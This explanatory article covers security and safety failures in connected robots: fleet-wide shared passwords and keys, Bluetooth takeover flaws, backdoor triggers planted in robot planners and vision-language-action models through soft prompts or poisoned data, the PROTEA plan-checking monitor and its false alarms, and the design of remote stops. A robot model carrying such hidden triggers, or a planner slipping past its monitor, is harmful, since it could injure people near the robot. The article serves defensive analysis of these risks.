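The shared password is also more likely to leak, because every robot contains a copy. Suppose that each robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that someone extracts the password stored on it, and that these events are independent. With separate passwords, the expected number of exposed robots is

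11,000 × 0.0001 = 1.1 per year

With a shared password, a single extraction anywhere is enough. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9999^11,000 ≈ 0.67

and the expected number of exposed robots is about 0.67 × 11,000, or roughly 7,300. The danger grows as the product sells. With 22,000 robots, the chance of a leak rises to 89%, and each leak exposes twice as many machines. These probabilities are only illustrative, and Yarbo's real position was worse, since every copy of its phone app also contained a fleet-wide login.

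A leaked password is also harder to replace when the whole fleet shares it. Instead of updating one robot, the manufacturer has to reach every robot, including those switched off until spring.

Robots with different passwords can still be compromised together if those passwords are all derived from one secret. Yarbo said in May that it would derive each robot's credentials from the device's identity. Such a scheme normally needs a master secret, because otherwise anyone who knew a serial number could calculate the password. A thief who stole the master secret from the company's server would again have access to 11,000 robots. Engineers can reduce this risk by having each robot create its own secret key that never leaves the device, so that the server stores only the matching public key. Even then, someone who controls the server can use its legitimate authority to command the whole fleet.

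### Unitree's newer robots

Unitree's assurance about its newer models concerned the CloudSail tunnel, but those models had other shared secrets. In 2025, Mayoral-Vilches found that the G1 humanoid used the same encryption keys across the fleet, so anyone who extracted them from one robot could undo that encryption on the others. The robot also sent reports to outside servers every five minutes.

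*CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a February entry from the Spanish cybersecurity agency INCIBE, described a similar mistake in the encryption of firmware updates. The flaw appeared to affect every model that Unitree then sold. The decryption key was available to anyone who looked for it, so an unauthorised person could alter an update and a robot might accept it. Encryption of this kind hides a file's contents but, unlike a signature, does not prove who produced it. The entry notes that nobody had publicly documented a way to insert an altered update into Unitree's delivery process, so the flaw was a weakness in one layer of protection and not a complete takeover.

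Five months earlier, on 20 September 2025, Makris and Finisterre had disclosed UniPwn, a flaw that allowed a complete takeover of the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. A new robot has no Wi-Fi connection, so the owner's phone sends it the network name and password over Bluetooth. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* lists the design errors in this step as hard-coded keys, weak checks on who was connecting and unsafe handling of commands. A nearby stranger could pass for the owner, and the robot would run part of the stranger's message as a command with root access. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) says all four models had the flaw because their firmware comes from a common codebase.

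UniPwn needed neither a tunnel nor an internet connection. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* quotes the researchers' warning that an infected robot could automatically find and infect other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range. Such an infection grows only if each infected robot passes it to more than one other on average. A robot dog alone in a house would probably infect nothing, but the infection could spread much more easily in a warehouse or laboratory with twenty robots. TechRadar notes that the spread would also depend on how owners had configured and updated their robots.

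The set-up process was again a point of entry in 2026. Security researcher Olivier Laflamme spent about three months on the G1 and published his results on 27 August under the name UniBLEed, according to Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026). He could get root access to the computer that runs the robot's movement, cameras and speakers from Bluetooth range, without a password or pairing. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) places the Bluetooth part of the flaw in the software that receives the Wi-Fi details, the same stage of set-up that UniPwn had exploited. Laflamme also says that a hacked G1 could infect another, but he tested this on only two robots in one room.

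Unitree responded very differently this time than in 2025, when it spoke of hackers who had obtained a key illegally. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree fixed the cloud service part of the flaw in July, before Laflamme published, and that he received $6,700 in rewards and praised its security team for responding quickly. The fix on the robots themselves is less certain. On 28 August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) identified no firmware version with a confirmed fix. Four days later, Unitree released version 1.5.5.0, which reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked it.

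### When every robot has its own key and the fleet is still open

One part of UniBLEed shows why giving each robot its own credentials is not enough. Each G1 had its own secret key, but Unitree's cloud service would give that key to any logged-in customer without checking whether the customer owned the robot.

Authentication verifies who a user is, while authorisation determines what that user may do. CISA found that Yarbo's server, in addition to accepting a shared login, did not check which mowers a user was allowed to control. Anyone with valid credentials, even an ordinary customer's own, could send commands to any mower. CISA warned that replacing the shared login would not solve the problem until the server also checked permissions for each device, which Yarbo says it now does.

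In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal got thousands of Romo robot vacuums, made by the drone company DJI, to identify themselves and follow his commands. *Your Yarbo lawnmower is a backdoor into your Wi-Fi network* (Sims) puts the number of DJI devices at more than 10,000. Hollister compares the case directly with Yarbo's, since access to one robot gave access to them all. *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access* (Tatar, 2026) reports that the exposed data included live camera images, microphone audio and maps of people's homes. DJI issued automatic patches.

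Shark's vacuums are the clearest example, even though each had its own digital certificate for connecting to the cloud. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a researcher known as tokay0 found the permissions attached to these certificates were far too broad. A certificate taken from one vacuum could be used to send commands to others in the same cloud region. The researcher bought two vacuums and used the first to take control of the second. He then watched one region for 24 hours and saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers, about 674,000 of them from vacuums that sent replies linked to the command feature.

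Shark fixed this in July 2026 by changing permissions in the cloud, so owners did not have to install anything. A missing permission check can be disastrous while it lasts, but it is much easier to fix than a password stored on every robot.

Mammotion's robot mowers had similar problems. *Des tondeuses Mammotion pouvaient être piratées à distance* (Olivier, 2026) reports 14 flaws in the company's online services, some of which allowed remote control of a machine. It also reports that an intruder could have retrieved about 337,000 accounts.

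| Robot | What failed | Reported number | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go1 | One key opened the whole tunnel service | 1,919 | Devices that had ever connected; two were online |
| Yarbo | One root password and one messaging login for all | More than 11,000 | Robots that Makris could track |
| DJI Romo | Access to one vacuum reached the others | More than 10,000 | DJI devices that Azdoufal reportedly hijacked |
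| Shark vacuums | Separate certificates with excessive permissions | About 674,000 | Serial numbers in one region with replies linked to the command feature |
| Mammotion | 14 flaws in online services | About 337,000 | Customer accounts open to retrieval |

These numbers are not directly comparable, and except for the DJI figure, they describe what an intruder could have reached or seen, not what anyone took over. If each Yarbo, DJI and Shark robot had had its own credentials and the server had enforced them, one extracted secret would have exposed only one machine. The Go1 is different because its key belonged to the people who managed the service, and a management key gives access to everything by design. A manufacturer can reduce that risk by giving the key to very few people, or avoid it by not building a service that needs one.

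These cases attracted attention because they were extreme, so they can't show how common such flaws are. A database that the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched on 2 December 2026 gives a broader view. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that it contains 255 flaws specific to robots, and that an attacker could exploit 167 of them (65.5%) over a network with no login and no action by the user. About half (127) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software. Manufacturers may also have fixed some of the others without announcing it. The database covers only published flaws, so the true proportions may differ.

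### Intention and carelessness

Yarbo built its tunnel on purpose and set up its robots to restore it, but there is no evidence that the company used the tunnel to spy on customers or drive their mowers. It is unclear whether anyone at Unitree made a considered decision to put the service on Go1 robots sold abroad.

In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* concluded with high confidence that Videostrong, a manufacturer of television set-top boxes, had deliberately built a backdoor into its products and sold access to criminals. The backdoor had enrolled more than 1.3 million boxes in the botnet. The evidence of bad intent was that the backdoor appeared in many models and brands over several years, had its own servers, and loaded its malicious code only after a box's first start, which hid it from Google's tests.

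Nothing comparable has come to light about Unitree or Yarbo. A company that wanted a private means of surveillance would have good reason to keep other intruders out, and both companies left their remote access badly protected. Carelessness is therefore the likelier explanation, but this is not proof, because poor security could also serve as an excuse. Even if carelessness was the cause, there would still be the risk of a government order, which is part of the concern behind the US restriction on foreign robots.

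Under either explanation, anyone with the secret can get in. For example, the Chinese router maker Zbtlink states in TechRadar's *Another top router maker accused of firmware having backdoors* that a hidden remote-control feature was solely for after-sales maintenance. Researchers at the security firm VulnCheck took control of their own test router by impersonating the company's command server, which would have worked whatever the feature's purpose.

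Connection records may not show why someone connected either. Researchers found suspicious connections with root access on routers from another company, GL.iNet, and attributed them to attackers. On 4 December 2026, GL.iNet said its own staff may have made some of them while investigating and repairing the damage, according to KBY Technologies' *GL.iNet Reverse Shells* (2026).

The manufacturer's intent affects what an owner should do next. An owner should install the update as soon as possible if the manufacturer was careless, but disconnecting or replacing the robot is safer if the manufacturer was malicious, because the update could bring a new backdoor. Makris and Finisterre advised Go1 owners to take their robots off the network permanently, while Yarbo asked its customers to connect theirs to receive the fix.

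## Changing what a robot does by replacing its AI model or instructions

An update can change how a robot behaves without changing its program code, because it may contain only a retrained AI model or a few sentences of instructions. One update can also affect many behaviors at once. In November 2026, the Chinese company Noetix Robotics released an update for its humanoid Bumi that covered speech, dancing, daily operation and coordination with other robots, according to Gasgoo's *Noetix Robotics Rolls Out OTA V3.2.0 Update for Bumi Robot* (2026).

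### Where a robot's goals and habits sit

| Place | How the manufacturer changes it | Size of the change | What the owner might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy weights | New model file, or a new model on the server | Up to several gigabytes, though small add-on files also work | Different movements, new skills, new failures |
| Standing instructions | New text file, or an edit on the server | A few words to a few pages | A different manner, new refusals, different priorities |
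| Task rules | Software or settings update | A few lines | Tasks that end sooner, functions that disappear |
| Limits in separate code | Firmware or settings update, if the design allows remote changes | A few numbers | Faster or slower movement, which the owner can measure |

A policy's weights are the numbers set during its training. A large policy has billions of them, and no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "keep away from the stove", but together they account for much of what a robot can do. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that the Californian company Figure compared two models for its humanoid that were similar except that one was first trained on a large collection of human behaviour. That model completed 56% of whole household tasks, while the other completed 9%.

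A manufacturer can also change behaviour without replacing all the weights. One method is a soft prompt, a short series of tunable lists of numbers that the software places before every request to a language model. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, a soft prompt of 64 lists contains about 262,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size.

Standing instructions are ordinary text that a language-model planner receives with each request. Ashok, Babel and colleagues (2026), in *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?*, reviewed the instructions in ten selected studies of social robots. While 90% defined the robot's identity, only 30% included ethical limits. None described what the robot could sense or do, or disclosed to users that a language model was in use. These were research robots, and commercial products may have fuller instructions. But if a robot's limits were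 never written down, its owner has no record of them to compare with a new version.

Task rules are the code around the model that determines which skills the planner may use, how long it may keep trying and when it must ask a person. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm whose planner could call only nine functions, such as opening the gripper or handing control to the policy, and had at most 20 turns per attempt. Deleting one of those functions would remove an ability without changing the model.

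#### When the planner runs on a server

If the planner runs on the manufacturer's servers, the manufacturer can change the robot's behaviour without installing anything on it. A new model can make a large difference. РБК-Україна's *Робопес Spot тепер бачить усе* reports that Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot went from 23% to 98% accuracy at reading industrial instruments after it received a new Google model. A company that hosts such a model could make or reverse a change of that size overnight.

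The protections around the update channel do not prevent this kind of change. The robot receives no file, so it has no signature to check, and secure boot detects no change because the robot's own software is the same. The company that makes the change may not be the robot's manufacturer. Zhang and colleagues, for example, ran their planner on Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose Google model.

A server could attach the version numbers of its model and instructions to every answer, and the robot could record them. This would reveal unannounced changes by an honest manufacturer, but a dishonest one could keep sending the old numbers. An owner can also repeat the same set of requests every week and compare the results, which would catch a change in common tasks but probably miss one in rare tasks.

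### Why a new model is harder to check than new code

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, point out that a retrained robot skill has no changelog and that testers can only check it statistically, by running it many times and counting the failures. With ordinary code, engineers can compare two versions line by line, and a well-designed test gives the same result each time.

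Rare failures easily escape this kind of test. Suppose a new policy spills a hot drink once in 1,000 attempts. The chance that 100 test runs show no spill is

0.999^100 ≈ 0.90

Even after 300 runs without a spill, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Training adds more uncertainty. Qin and colleagues trained the same method several times from different random starting points, and its best success rate on one long task ranged from 23.3% to 73.3%.

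#### A better average can hide broken tasks

Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of their system on ten simulated tasks. One kept its original policy, while the other retrained the policy after every 30 attempts and used each new version without checking it. Average success was 64.8% with the original policy and 65.8% with the retrained ones, but the retrained version did better on four tasks and worse on six. It succeeded at sorting blocks 42% of the time, compared with 6% for the original, and at returning a misplaced object 50% of the time, compared with 92%.

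Each figure comes from 50 attempts after a single learning run, so differences of a few points mean little. The drop from 92% to 50% is too large to be explained by the choice of test attempts. But the two versions had also stored different notes on what worked, which may explain part of the gap.

A third version tested each new policy for up to 25 attempts, with the old one as a backup, and adopted it only if overall success and earlier skills held up. This version rejected 5 of 12 new policies and averaged 73.8%. Checking reduced the problem, but this version still did worse than the original policy on five of the ten tasks.

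The researchers then tried three tasks on a real arm. On one task, success rose from 35% to 70% after an update that passed the check. On another, they forced through an update that the system had not requested, and success was 20% instead of 40% (four successes in 20 attempts instead of eight). That difference could easily be chance.

Adding software to a robot can cause new failures even when its policy is unchanged. *Back on Track* (2026) describes a filter that intervenes when a robot seems about to fail. In 3,000 paired trials, it raised the success rate from 72.6% to 81.5%, preventing 369 failures but causing 102 in attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. Such an update would make the robot worse for an owner who relies on one of the tasks that now fail.

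#### Forgetting

Retraining can damage old skills because the same weights serve many tasks. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for real robot arms on five tasks, one after another. Separate policies for each task averaged 86.9 points out of 100. The policy trained in sequence averaged 31.4, with 20 on the first task and 0 on the second. Mixing some old examples into each round of training raised the average to 97.2.

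*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found that, in simulation, large pretrained models forgot little when training included just 2% of the old data, but forgot a lot when it included none. It also found that brief further training restored skills that had seemed lost.

A manufacturer can therefore avoid much of this damage by keeping its old training data and retesting old tasks, but only for tasks it knows about. If a hospital has taught its robot a special way to deliver samples, that routine may be in neither the manufacturer's data nor its tests.

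Stricter tests before release can also block good updates, some of which could be urgent repairs. Qin and colleagues built a release check that blocked all 12 versions they had deliberately made worse, but it rejected 22.5% of the good ones. A separate detector, which looked for drops in performance after release, caught nine of the 12.

After an update, engineers also have to repeat safety tests on the new policy together with its monitor, filter and fallback. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot models and systems, notes that a safety claim holds only for a specific policy, robot body and set of conditions. Reverting to the old model is a sensible precaution but may not fully restore performance. Qin and colleagues point out that the robot's surroundings may have changed since that model was trained.

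### A planner with a hidden trigger

These failures are accidents, but an attacker can also train a model to misbehave when a particular word or object appears and to work normally otherwise. Machine-learning researchers call this a backdoor or trojan, although it is a learned response and does not let anyone log in to the robot.

In *MuTRAP* (2025), Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues at Binghamton University in New York put such triggers into a robot planner. They presented the work at IROS 2026, a major robotics conference. The language model stayed unaltered on a central server. The triggers were entirely in the soft prompt, the 64 lists of numbers (described above) that adapted the model to household work. An inspector who examined only the main model would therefore find nothing wrong. The researchers assumed an attacker who could supply the soft prompt's training data or interfere with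 its training, but could not touch the robot or the main model.

Across seven language models, the attack success rate was between 97.3% and 100%. On requests without a trigger, the planners scored between 99.4% and 100% for avoiding harmful steps.

The team also measured how well five of the models did normal work on six tasks in a household simulator. Average success rose slightly after the attack for all five. For Llama-2-7B, it rose from 68.8% to 70.7%. Success on individual tasks changed much more. The same model's success rate fell from 96.9% to 61.5% at working on a computer and rose from 4.7% to 50.8% at watching television. A manufacturer that looked only at the average would have approved the poisoned version. Task-by-task results would have shown large changes, but harmless retraining can cause those too.

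The researchers demonstrated the attack with a robot arm on a wheeled base and a table holding toy fruit, a toy knife and a toy hand. The request was "serve apple herical", with "herical" as the trigger (Popular Science gives it as "CF"). The robot put the apple on the cutting board and picked up the knife as usual, but the plan's last step was to cut the hand. The staged demonstration showed that a real arm could carry out such a plan.

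Ordinary testing is unlikely to include a made-up word like "herical". A tester who added nonsense words might have a better chance of finding the attack, because words other than the trigger sometimes set it off. With ten triggers in one planner, this happened in up to 2.5% of cases.

### PROTEA: a second model that checks the plan

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence built by the same group. A second language model reads the robot's plan and decides whether it is harmful. PROTEA removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room, then checks the plan one step at a time while keeping a record of what has changed. The record matters because a harmful plan may consist of steps that are each harmless on their own. In the team's robot demonstration, for example, a container of medicine ends up in the trash along with the box that holds it.

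To test PROTEA, the researchers hid 91 kinds of harmful behaviour in ordinary household plans. They compared PROTEA with a simpler method in which the judge reads the whole plan at once. In the table, recall is the share of harmful plans the judge caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

| Judge model | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | PROTEA: precision | PROTEA: recall |
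|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.902 | 0.940 | 0.807 | 0.924 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.963 | 0.855 | 0.754 | 0.856 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.929 | 0.955 | 0.689 | 0.946 |

For these three models, PROTEA mostly added false alarms. With PROTEA, Grok-3-mini missed about one harmful plan in 19, and almost a third of its alarms were wrong. The judges flagged a robot for walking toward a trash can, or for throwing away clean towels. PROTEA helped three other models that had missed more harmful plans. One of them, Phi-4, had caught only 50.7% of harmful plans when it read each plan whole. All the models had the most trouble with the loss of important items, such as keys, wallets and phones.

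Shiqi Zhang of the Binghamton team told Popular Science that PROTEA is "reasonably accurate". That description is fair for a laboratory test, but false alarms would matter more in a home, where almost every plan is harmless. If a judge wrongly stopped 5% of harmless plans, a robot with 40 tasks a day would stop about twice a day, and many owners would switch the judge off. The models tested are now old and fairly small, so current ones would probably do better.

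Even a better judge would have to be independent. PROTEA assumes that its judge is trustworthy, but if the manufacturer hosts both the planner and the judge, anyone who can replace one can probably replace the other.

### Hidden triggers in models that control movement directly

PROTEA works because a planner writes its steps down, but a vision-language-action model maps camera images and words directly to movement, so there may be no written plan to check. An ordinary object in the robot's view can also trigger the harmful behaviour, as in an attack that the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes.

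Robot companies often start from a base model that someone else trained, then retrain it on their own data. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, tested whether a hidden trigger would survive this retraining. They made base models respond to triggers, such as a blue mug, and then retrained the models on clean data. On a real robot arm, the attack still scored 79.8%, compared with 36.6% for *BadVLA* (2025), an earlier attack. Without the trigger, the models succeeded at 95.0% of normal tasks, close to the 96.4% of clean models. The attack survived because retraining changes some parts of a model far less than others.

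The 79.8% figure measures how badly the trigger disrupted the robot's task, adjusted for any loss in normal performance. It does not mean that the arm made a movement the attacker chose four times in five. But disruption would be enough to hurt someone if the robot were carrying boiling water.

An attacker may not need access to the model. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports a strong attack that poisons only 1% of the training data. In a collection of 10,000 recorded movements, that would be 100 movements, which one dishonest contractor could supply.

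A correctly signed update can therefore carry a harmful model whether or not the manufacturer knows it. The manufacturer may have deliberately trained the model to cause harm, started from a poisoned base model, bought poisoned recordings, or missed a regression. Reproducible builds help much less with a model than with ordinary code. An auditor would need the training data and a great deal of computing power to repeat the training, and an exact repeat would reproduce any hidden trigger too. These studies are laboratory work, and none reports a hidden trigger in a commercial robot.

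### What an independent controller can and cannot stop

One proposed remedy is a small controller between the model and the motors. It checks each command against fixed limits on speed, force and area, and blocks or reduces any that exceed them. Because it is a short program, engineers can test it far more thoroughly than a model with billions of weights. Qin and colleagues trace the idea to the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a more capable but unverified one malfunctions.

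Such limits work well against violent movement. The energy of a moving arm is

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

A robot arm with a moving mass of 10 kg has 20 joules of kinetic energy at 2 metres per second, but about 0.3 joules at 0.25 metres per second. A speed limit keeps the energy low whether a dangerous command comes from a bad update, a hidden trigger or an intruder. A fixed boundary can likewise keep a mower on the lawn.

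A humanoid needs more than fixed limits, because it can fall. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026) tested a separate supervisor that could abort an acrobatic movement or switch to a protective fall. The supervisor protected the robot's head across 16 versions of the main policy, but engineers have to retrain part of it for each new policy. The test was about damage to the robot, so it is only indirect evidence about the safety of people nearby.

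Limits can also stop a robot from doing its job. Qin and colleagues tested a safety filter on six simulated tasks, and it cut violations by 98% to 100% on five of them. But it did this by discarding most of the robot's movements, and the robot completed none of the tasks. The main cause was a badly placed forbidden zone across the middle of the workspace, so the result is only weak evidence about well-chosen limits. It does show that tests of a safety filter need to measure whether the robot still completes its tasks, as well as how many violations occur.

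The controller's more basic weakness is that many harmful actions look like normal ones. The Binghamton robot could cut a hand in the same place, and with the same speed and force, as it would an apple. Throwing away medicine takes no unusual movement. The controller also cannot make a robot act when it should, for instance by calling for help when someone has fallen.

How much force is safe also depends on what the robot is holding. A push of 10 newtons through a fingertip of one square centimetre exerts a pressure of 100 kilopascals. Through a knife edge 20 millimetres long and 0.1 millimetres wide, the same push exerts 5,000 kilopascals. A force limit that is safe for an empty gripper may therefore be dangerous for one holding a knife, and the controller would need to recognise the knife. That requires cameras and probably another learned model, which would again be difficult to check.

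The controller must also be out of reach of the update channel. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici's *SoK* calls for hard limits at the control level, as part of coordinated defences across the whole robot. But if the manufacturer can rewrite those limits remotely, they protect people from a faulty model but not from the manufacturer or anyone who has gained control of its access. One compromise is to let remote updates lower a limit but require someone at the robot to raise it. Even lowering a limit can be dangerous during a task, since a robot that suddenly has less force available may drop the patient it is lifting.

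## Stopping a robot remotely without causing an accident

A robot that loses all power may fall on somebody, so the way it stops matters. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A Category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A Category 1 stop uses the motors to brake, then cuts their power once the machine is at rest. A Category 2 stop also uses the motors to brake but leaves their power on so they can hold the machine in position.

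An emergency stop must be Category 0 or 1, both of which end by cutting power, because software can still move a machine that has power. Machinery safety rules also require a deliberate reset afterward. Releasing the button only makes a restart possible, and someone must then give a separate start command. Without that separate command, the machine could start moving while a person was reaching into it to free a trapped hand.

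### Why cutting the power is dangerous for a walking robot

Cutting the power works well for an arm bolted to a factory floor, because its brakes clamp when the current stops, holding it in place. But a walking robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. It crumples if its joints go slack and topples if brakes lock them in mid-step.

The energy of the fall depends on the robot's mass and on how far its centre of mass drops. For a 70 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.8 metres,

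energy = mass × gravity × drop = 70 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 550 joules

That is about 27 times the energy of the 10 kg arm moving at 2 metres per second in the earlier example. A 10 kg weight would have to fall 5.6 metres to gain as much. If the robot is 1.6 metres tall and falls over without bending, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second. A person in the way would absorb only part of the energy, but even a small part could cause a serious injury.

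*Beyond the Collision*, a Machine Design article by Nathan Bivans of FORT Robotics, argues that a Category 0 stop may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted it. Bivans wants robots to slow down, change route or pause before they resort to an emergency stop. He has a commercial interest in more elaborate safety systems, but his point about the danger of Category 0 stops is physically sound.

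A robot can stop more gently in several ways, and they need different amounts of power and working software.

| Response | Power needed | Software and sensors needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding its balance | Continuous, for as long as the stop lasts | The whole balance system | The robot falls if the battery runs out or the software fails |
| Kneeling, then cutting power | A few seconds | The whole balance system, for a few seconds | Needs level, clear floor |
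| Controlled descent to the floor | A second or two | Joint control and a sense of which way is down | Takes up floor space where someone may be standing |
| Damped collapse | None from the battery | None | Slows the fall but does not steer it |

Holding balance is a Category 2 stop, so it cannot serve as the emergency stop. Kneeling and controlled descent can be Category 1 stops, since the power goes off at the end. In a two-second descent, the joints have to absorb the 550 joules at an average of 275 watts. A damped collapse works because an electric motor resists being turned when a circuit connects its windings to each other, even without a battery.

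Whether a remote stop should cut power immediately or let the robot lower itself first depends on what has gone wrong. A working robot that is stopped because a child has run toward it can kneel. A robot whose balance controller has crashed can't, and one running hostile software might use its last seconds of power to strike someone. A manufacturer could limit both problems by putting the program that lowers the robot on a small separate computer with its own battery. A hardware timer could then cut the motor power after, say, three seconds, even if the robot was still descending.

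Humanoid manufacturers were slow to provide even a basic stop. Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, told an industry conference in 2025 that the sector lacked the "easy big red button" (Tech Briefs, 2025). *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, including control methods that cope with falls and broken parts. Fewer dealt with cybersecurity or standards, though a safe remote stop depends on these as well as on physical safety.

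### The unfinished standard for robots that can fall over

The new safety standard for balancing robots is ISO 25785-1. According to its proposal, published by the British standards body BSI, the existing standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, and the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around.

The standard is still a committee draft. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* listed it at stage 30.20 in June 2026, meaning the committee had begun consulting on the draft. A wider vote and final approval come later. In ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, Carole Franklin of the American trade group A3 gives a target of about May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard.

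The drafters have had trouble agreeing on what a humanoid is. Franklin says robots differ too much in their arms, legs and wheels for a definition based on shape. The draft instead covers any industrial robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. This is a better test for safety, because a two-wheeled balancing robot also falls over when it loses power.

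The people drafting safety standards for humanoid robots are debating how much detail to prescribe. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a company that takes part in the drafting, favours defining the safe outcome and letting manufacturers decide how to achieve it. A rule that every robot must kneel within two seconds would be easy to test but wrong for a robot on stairs. Requiring only that robots reach a safe state would suit all of them, but manufacturers could interpret it very differently. A workable compromise would let the manufacturer choose the response but require tests of it with a flat battery, a crashed computer and a load in the robot's hands.

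The standard's scope has also been difficult to set because, Franklin says, the drafters are trying to avoid overlap with neighbouring standards. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction only a person controls, including by remote control. A humanoid in a home would come under the standard for service robots, whose revision had reached the final approval phase in June 2026, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*.

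### Delay and lost contact

A stop command takes time to arrive, and the robot keeps moving until it does. At 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, a delay of 0.4 seconds means

1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 metres

of further travel. The full distance is longer if a person has to notice the danger on a video link. Suppose that the 0.4 seconds covers both the delay of the picture and that of the command, that the operator needs 0.7 seconds to react, and that the robot slows by 1.5 metres per second every second. The reaction adds 1.05 metres and the braking adds 0.75 metres, for a total of 2.4 metres. A remote stop therefore can't replace sensors on the robot that detect a person and stop it directly. It is more useful for slower problems, such as a robot that has started throwing away medicine.

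Networks can deliver messages out of order. If an operator sends "walk" and then "stop", the walk command may arrive second and set the robot moving again. Numbering the messages lets the robot ignore any older than the last one it obeyed.

A stop command may never reach the robot, so engineers have the controller send the robot a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals. Each heartbeat restarts a timer on the robot. If the timer runs out, the robot stops without waiting for a command.

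The difficulty is deciding how long a gap between heartbeats to allow. Suppose the robot is meant to receive ten heartbeats a second, and the network loses 1% of them at random.

| Missed heartbeats that trigger a stop | Approximate travel before the stop begins | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 m | About 3.6 an hour |
| 3 | 0.45 m | About one every 28 hours |
| 5 | 0.75 m | About one every 32 years |

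The calculation that favours waiting for five missed heartbeats assumes that networks lose messages at random, but real networks do not. A robot that walks behind a metal shelf or into a lift may lose every message for several seconds, and all three settings would then stop it. To avoid that, the manufacturer would have to allow several seconds of silence. If it allowed ten, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second could travel 15 metres after losing contact before it began to stop.

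A robot that stops when it loses contact is an easy target for a jammer, a transmitter that drowns out radio messages with noise. The attacker needs no password, and encryption does not help, because the attacker only has to block messages. A thief could freeze a warehouse's security robots this way, and a vandal could block a hospital corridor by stopping a robot in it. A robot that carries on without contact avoids this, but an ordinary fault such as a broken router can then keep a real stop command from reaching it, so it keeps walking after someone presses the stop button on a screen.

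How a robot should respond to a lost connection depends on what it was using the connection for. If a person was steering it remotely, nobody is in control once contact ends, so it should stop within a fraction of a second. A robot that steers itself and can detect people nearby has less reason to stop abruptly. It could slow down, put down what it is carrying and move to a place where it blocks nobody. This removes most of what someone could gain by jamming the signal, and the robot still comes to rest if the connection stays down.

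Bivans goes further and wants safety to become a "networked utility", in which robots request permission from a site-wide controller to enter areas and constantly exchange heartbeat signals with their surroundings. This could prevent collisions that a single robot cannot predict. But a failed controller or a jammer could then affect every robot on the site.

### When a whole fleet stops at once

A hundred stopped robots can block a city, even though one is usually only a nuisance. Driverless taxis provide the best evidence, because they are already numerous and depend on remote staff.

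On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered safety stops. Stopping put some passengers at risk. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road, and mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. The doors opened, but GDN Online reports that some people hesitated to step out into heavy traffic. Police said nobody was injured.

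#### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

The best-documented case involves Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait until they get an answer.

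Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. In a later filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) put the surge at about 5 p.m. The company suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. and directed the cars to park or return to their depots.

A small overload is enough to cause long waits. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. Suppose each operator takes 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If the cars send 180 a minute, the queue grows by 40 a minute and reaches 400 after ten minutes. A car that joins the queue then will wait at its intersection for nearly three minutes. The cars behind it will wait too, even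 if they haven't requested help.

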